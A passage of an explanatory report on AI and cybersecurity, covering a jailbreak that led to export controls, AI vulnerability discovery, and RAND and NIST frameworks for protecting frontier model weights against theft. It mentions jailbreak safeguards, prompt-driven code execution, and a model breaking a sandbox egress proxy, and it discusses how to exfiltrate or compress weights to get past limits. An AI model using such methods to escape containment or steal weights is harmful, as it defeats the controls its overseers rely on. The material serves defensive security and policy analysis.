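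In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls, and that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked it in over 99% of cases. The reported trigger was therefore a weakness in the safeguards, not the model's skill as such. Cyber ability was probably the main worry, since the framework that Anthropic later published for rating jailbreaks deals with cyber misuse.

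Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot watch for misuse or ban users, and users can train the models to stop refusing requests. When NIST ran several models on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities as of June 2026, averaged 11 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. NIST also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which averaged 17 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its average was still somewhat below the 22 steps that Mythos Preview, the leading American model in the spring, averaged in AISI's first test.

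The gap between open-source and restricted models is smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Axios reported in June that some open-source models already found bugs about as well as Mythos. A criminal gang with ordinary resources can therefore probably find new flaws with AI today, but building reliable exploits against well-protected software still requires the restricted models or a way around their safeguards. This gives defenders a temporary advantage.

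### What defenders gain

Software makers have used AI models to search their own code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, worked with Anthropic throughout 2026, and one of its engineers told Pogorelec that each round of scanning had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Mythos 5.2 nevertheless roughly doubled the discovery rate of Mythos 5.1. An unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. A product that passes one model's scan may therefore still have flaws that a newer or different model will find.

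Astra also wrote patches for the flaws it discovered in the browser and the operating system, and OpenAI reported the findings to the makers. Models can find configuration mistakes too. In a two-week trial, AISI used several models to look for such mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and it fixed several real ones. A contractor could check its isolated zones the same way.

A patch protects customers only after they install it. Axios noted that companies often need to test patches first and that many fixes require taking a system offline. Small contractors now receive more patches than before, and attackers can use each one to develop an exploit, which may take a few hours. In the short run, better vulnerability discovery helps companies that patch within a day or so and may hurt the rest. The second revision of SP 800-171 requires contractors only to correct flaws "in a timely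 manner".

Proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw entirely. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This kind of work used to take years, and the proofs for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

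Many of the flaws exploited in these tests were memory errors, so widespread use of proofs would remove much of what attackers look for. The proofs so far cover only a small part of the software that a contractor runs, and a VPN device benefits only if its maker adopts them. They also do little against vulnerabilities that attackers create. For example, a proof about Orion's source code would have stayed correct, because the attackers inserted the backdoor during the build.

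### Which requirements depend on zero-days being rare

The requirements most at risk put a single piece of software between the attacker and the files. Isolation is the main example when a contractor does it with firewalls or virtual machines, which can have flaws too. Physical separation does not have this weakness. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench included three egress proxies, programs that control what a network may send to the internet, and Astra broke one of them, so even the kind of rule that defeated the SolarWinds backdoor can fail.

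Patching, rebuilding from a trusted state and checking devices can all fail against a zero-day, as the MITRE case showed, so they protect less as zero-days become common. Diverse designs also protect less, because the requirement for them relies on a second zero-day taking more effort to find than it would for an attacker who can find them quickly.

These measures still slow attackers down and stop the many who have no zero-day, and two barriers from different makers are still much better than one.

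Several other requirements are designed for cases where an intruder has already broken in. A zero-day does not help an intruder tell a decoy from a real file server or retrieve design files that the company has moved off the network. It also does not supply the second person's approval under dual authorization, unless the flaw is in the system that records the approval. Defenders can hunt for intruders without knowing the flaw, and the models' weak results at evasion suggest that hunting and monitoring will catch a fair number of AI-run intrusions for now.

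CMMC Level 3 omits all of these except hunting and monitoring. If a contractor followed it and separated its CUI with one firewall, an attacker with a zero-day for that firewall would leave the contractor relying almost entirely on its monitoring team, which might have only a few hours to respond. If the contractor followed all of SP 800-172, the attacker would also have to avoid decoys and would find fewer files to take. A small company that cannot afford all of this would probably benefit most from physical separation, because an attacker could not use a firewall flaw to reach sensitive files on machines with no internet connection.

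## Stealing the weights of a frontier AI model

SP 800-172 protects documents, such as the design files for a weapon. The weights of the best model at a company like Anthropic or OpenAI are more valuable and are stored in a single file. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. A thief who took the weights of a restricted model such as Mythos would also get its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

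### Why weights are not like design files

A tenth of a model's weights is probably of little use to a thief, whereas a tenth of a missile's design files would still reveal something. A complete copy of the weights gives the thief everything at once. RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, cited reports that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. It estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

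The developer cannot recall or patch a stolen copy. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. In both cases people who had received the files legitimately seem to have passed them on, so neither theft needed much skill. The commercial loss shrinks with time because newer models overtake a stolen one within a year or two, whereas stolen submarine data can stay useful for decades.

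A developer that sells access to its model cannot keep the weights on a few offline machines, as a contractor can with its design files, because each group of machines that answers customers needs a working copy. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that customers' requests are processed on rented chips, in shared data centres and at many locations, and that the same weights serve millions of requests without changing. All of these machines also have to process text written by strangers.

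The size of the weights partly makes up for this. A frontier model's weights can take up a terabyte or more, which is far more than an engineer can photograph or remember and takes time to send. Attackers can still move data on this scale when nobody limits the traffic, as Chinese hackers did when they took 614 gigabytes from a Navy contractor in 2018.

A commercial model's weights do not legally become controlled unclassified information just because they are dangerous or valuable, so an AI developer would be adopting SP 800-172 voluntarily unless a government contract required it.

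### RAND's five levels of attacker

The most widely used scale for weight theft comes from the same RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which the table compares with the Defense Science Board's tiers.

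| Level | Comparable effort | Closest tiers | Where the scales disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | I | An experienced hacker who attacks at random counts as OC1 but could belong to Tier II or III |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | II | A Tier III gang counts as OC2 when the target is a low priority |
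| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access and far fewer resources | III and part of IV | The tiers have no clear place for an employee who steals on their own initiative |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | IV to VI | A routine operation by a Tier VI state counts only as OC4 |
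| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | V and VI | Tier VI states stand out by running many operations at once, while OC5 covers a handful |

RAND's categories rank the effort behind a single operation, while the Board's tiers rank an actor's capability. China therefore stays at Tiers V and VI whatever it attacks, but one of its operations could fall anywhere from OC2 to OC5. RAND's categories are more useful to the owner of a single valuable target, who needs to know how much effort a state would put into attacking it. Nevo and colleagues estimated that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A leading AI developer should therefore expect OC4 attacks, and has to judge whether it is also among the few targets that merit an OC5 operation.

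According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, thought a national AI project would need the highest level of security only against a very capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. American developers already face an adversary of this kind.

AI agents make it harder to place attackers on this scale, as on the Board's, because one activist with agents can now do what used to take a team. RAND's definitions work slightly better here because they describe operations "comparable to" the work of a given number of people, so an analyst can count the agents as staff.

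### How likely each method is to work

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and asked experts how likely each was to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
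| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Running code on the server through a prompt | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the weights | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising equipment or services the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
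| Reading secrets from power use, timing or radio emissions | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These figures assume an average technology company with only basic security, and they count an attack as successful if it helps the thief at all, even when more steps remain. So the 5 for social engineering does not mean that four out of five phishing campaigns end with stolen weights. Even so, the scores for common methods differ strikingly little between columns. An OC5 operation differs mostly in the unusual methods, such as placing an agent on the staff or reaching an isolated network.

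The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and disagreed most about access to large stocks of zero-days and reading secrets from emissions. Many of those with a national security background said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concluded the scores could well be too low. The scores also date from 2024. The study gave amateurs the lowest score for finding a zero-day, which no longer seems right now that anyone can pay for a model that finds flaws in source code.

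### A developer that meets every requirement

Suppose a developer treats its weights as CUI and meets every requirement in SP 800-172. It keeps the weights in a zone behind firewalls, runs a monitoring team around the clock, hunts for intruders and plants decoys. It sells access to the model over the internet, and 200 of its researchers can load the weights directly to study or improve the model.

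**At OC3**, ten professionals spend several months on the attack. They can probably trick an employee or find a zero-day in a VPN device, but they must then cross into the zone with the weights while decoys and a monitoring team may expose them. The requirements should usually be enough against this route. A flaw in the software that runs the model is more dangerous, because a malicious prompt could give the attackers control of a machine that already holds the weights. Isolation does not help at that point, but the basic rule in SP 800-171 that blocks outgoing connections by default would help, as it did with the SolarWinds backdoor, if the machine can reach only the system that returns answers to customers.

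An OC3 attack by an insider is harder to stop. If one of the 200 researchers decides to copy the weights and sell them, they need nobody's approval unless the developer has chosen to extend dual authorization to copying them. Monitoring may not help much either, because loading the whole model is part of the researcher's job. RAND noted that many popular tools for debugging and studying models give the user full access to the weights.

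**At OC4**, about 100 people work on the theft for a year with up to $10 million. They can use several zero-days, which may get them through both the VPN device and the firewall around the weights. They can also go through a supplier or bribe an engineer. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can send a terabyte in a little over two hours. The developer's analysts would probably notice a server that suddenly sent out that much, and an automatic block could stop it, so a patient attacker would send the file slowly, disguised as the service's normal traffic. A careful developer has a fair chance of catching such an operation, as a careful contractor would have had at MITRE, but would not usually stop it.

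**At OC5**, attackers have the resources to tamper with chips or software before delivery, recruit several employees and look for flaws all at the same time, and they can keep trying for years. SP 800-172 would not stop them. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, even with much stronger measures than NIST's.

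### What RAND asks for beyond the requirements

RAND also defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker level with the same number. It listed SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 under SL3, and expected Level 3, which includes a selection of the SP 800-172 requirements, to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors". RAND therefore matched those requirements to a weaker adversary than NIST did, since NIST wrote them for adversaries that include states. They are only one entry in the SL3 list, and the table compares some of the others with the full SP 800-172.

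| RAND's measure | Level | In SP 800-172? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights | SL3 | Yes, though CMMC Level 3 omits them |
| Several people must approve any copy of the weights | SL3 | Only if the developer extends dual authorization to it |
| A few central copies on machines used for nothing else | SL3 | Isolation permits this but sets no number |
| Researchers use the weights through software that cannot copy them | SL3 | No |
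| Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | SL4 | No |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | No |
| Four independent layers of defence | SL4 | Diverse designs help, but no number of layers |
| Complete network isolation, except for sealed devices that run the model | SL5 | Permitted but not required |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, so that even someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot read it. For weights, RAND wanted the chip to generate the key itself and to run only code that auditors had checked and signed. That code could return only the model's answer. This would protect the weights in the OC3 example, where the attackers controlled a machine that held them in memory. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was valuable, but the version available for AI chips in 2024 was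 not ready for production and did not protect against physical attacks.

Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because the files are so large. RAND gave the example of a server that sends researchers no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. An attacker could shorten this by compressing the weights. Models still work fairly well with only 4 bits for each weight, so if the original used 16, the compressed copy would be 250 gigabytes and take 71 years. Many models also consist of parts that handle different inputs, and RAND thought that a quarter of such a model might be dangerous by itself. Copying the compressed quarter would take about 18 years, by which time the model would be obsolete. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which studies how far attackers can shrink a model before stealing it, still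 calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

A commercial model has to send out much more than 400 kilobytes an hour. For SL4, RAND suggested limiting a protected setup's total output in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights, but said that the exact figure needed more research. For a terabyte of weights, this allows 50 gigabytes of text a year, or roughly 400 tokens a second. One group of servers might manage with that, but a popular model needs many groups. An attacker who controlled 20 of them could take a twentieth of the file from each and have all of it in a year. Five groups would be enough for the 4-bit version. RAND also advised assuming that the useful size of the weights is a tenth of their actual size, which would cut the limit to about 40 tokens a second.

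This arithmetic may explain why the experts disagreed so much about limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Limits look like a strong defense for researchers and for models that a developer uses only internally, but for a model on sale they need to be combined with something like confidential computing.

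### Work on Security Level 5

Nobody had reached SL5 when RAND defined it, and RAND expected that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would involve. The non-profit task force behind it wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

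The draft keeps everything on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights sit in enclaves within that network, each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. Bandwidth across each enclave's boundary is physically limited, and people carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices. The buildings follow the government's construction rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against radio emissions, which would have helped the Moscow embassy. Two people must be present in the most sensitive areas, and staff vetting has five levels.

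Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem of selling the model because their main use case is a company close to automating AI research, which they expect to earn more from its own research than from customers. Their design could make training across several sites impractical, because people might have to carry daily updates by hand. Current chips also fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection relies on a separate processor, and the threat models of commercial chips exclude physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government.

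RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also covers the harder case of serving users. It describes sites that run a model with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and concludes that they can be built now with proven technology. Those restrictions rule out most commercial use, and RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

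### What developers have said they can withstand

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included two-person approval for access to the weights and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. Its policy at the time did not cover state programmes that targeted the company specifically, for example through new attack techniques or a compromised insider. In RAND's terms, Anthropic claimed to protect against OC3 but not most of OC4.

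Google DeepMind adopted RAND's levels directly. The 2025 versions of its safety framework recommended protection at about SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations don't establish that the company has reached those levels. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches its "Critical" level, as GPT-6 Astra did in 2026. The delay to Astra's development shows that the company takes the problem seriously, but not which attackers it can now keep out.

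Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that AI developers face threats from states beyond what any single company can address. They asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would help most. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof device for weights eighth. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments of the kind the study recommends, but Irregular cannot sell deterrence. The Defense Science Board had also concluded in 2013 that Tiers V and VI call for deterrence.

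### Insiders and the ideas behind the models

The best documented recent theft by an insider involved trade secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, over about a year he copied confidential material about Google's AI chips and supercomputers into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI.

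Ding's files resemble the design documents that SP 800-172 was written to protect, and its requirements fit those files better than they fit model weights. Tainting the files with a hidden alert might have exposed him, as might a rule that company laptops can upload only to approved services, but neither would have stopped him from remembering what he read.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, and identified 44 attack vectors. Better techniques have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about half every eight months, so a stolen idea can save a rival a lot of time and money. The rival can also use the idea in every later model it trains, while stolen weights give it only one model. But using the idea takes chips, data and engineers, whereas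 stolen weights work almost at once.

An important idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Some of the 20 experts who took part said that a major idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, and they ranked human sources as the most serious threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main defence, with each person knowing only part of the whole. Compartmentalizing ideas disrupts work more than compartmentalizing weights, because researchers work by talking to each other. Bandwidth limits don't help, because they depend on the secret being large.

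### Distillation, the cheaper route

A rival can get some of a model's value without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers, often through ordinary customer accounts, and trains its own model on them. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

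Distillation does not fit naturally into the six tiers, because it exploits no vulnerability. A wealthy company can do it with the skills of an ordinary customer. SP 800-172 does not help either, because it controls who may enter a system and these users are allowed in. RAND does cover distillation, and for SL3 it asks developers to detect and block suspicious patterns of questions across many accounts. In 2024 its experts gave distillation only a 20 to 40% chance of helping an OC3 or OC4 attacker. If the agencies are right about the scale of distillation, that estimate was too low.

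A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original and does not give the rival the original's weights, so a state that wanted the full abilities of a restricted model would still have a reason to steal them. But a company that can get most of what it needs through distillation, for the price of an account, has less reason to pay for an OC4 operation. Better protection of the weights may also push more rivals toward distillation.

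### A middle step or a false assurance

AI developers still have good reason to adopt SP 800-172. RAND included some SP 800-172 requirements in SL3 and advised organisations to implement each level properly before spending heavily on the next. Most attackers, including many state operators on routine missions, look for an easy way in, and decoys, isolation and threat hunting make that harder. The work also helps with reaching SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an addition to SP 800-53, the catalogue behind SP 800-172, so a developer that already isolates its systems and keeps good records has less to rebuild.

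Critics can answer that the developer would then hold a certificate for defending against advanced persistent threats while the states most likely to want its weights could still take them. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter as a warning. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the plans, even though their owners had every reason to protect them and worked under government security rules. The theft came before SP 800-172, so it does not show that the enhanced requirements would have failed, but it shows how far a state will go to get something it wants.

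The government's controls for moderate-impact systems, some of which Revision 3 adopted, are also a low starting point for this purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that AI data centres start from the high-impact set and then work out which additional controls their specialised chips and networks need.

For a developer whose weights sit on ordinary servers and whose researchers can copy them freely, SP 800-172 would be a real improvement against OC3 attackers and would make some OC4 operations fail. But compliance gives false assurance if the developer, or an agency that buys from it, takes it to mean that the weights are safe from China or Russia. A developer could avoid this by publishing the level of attacker it claims to withstand, as Anthropic did in 2025, alongside any certificate. The two additions that would help most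 are software that lets researchers use the weights without copying them and a hardware limit on what data can leave. RAND's urgent recommendations include hardening access to the weights, and it expected most of them to take about a year if a developer made them a priority.
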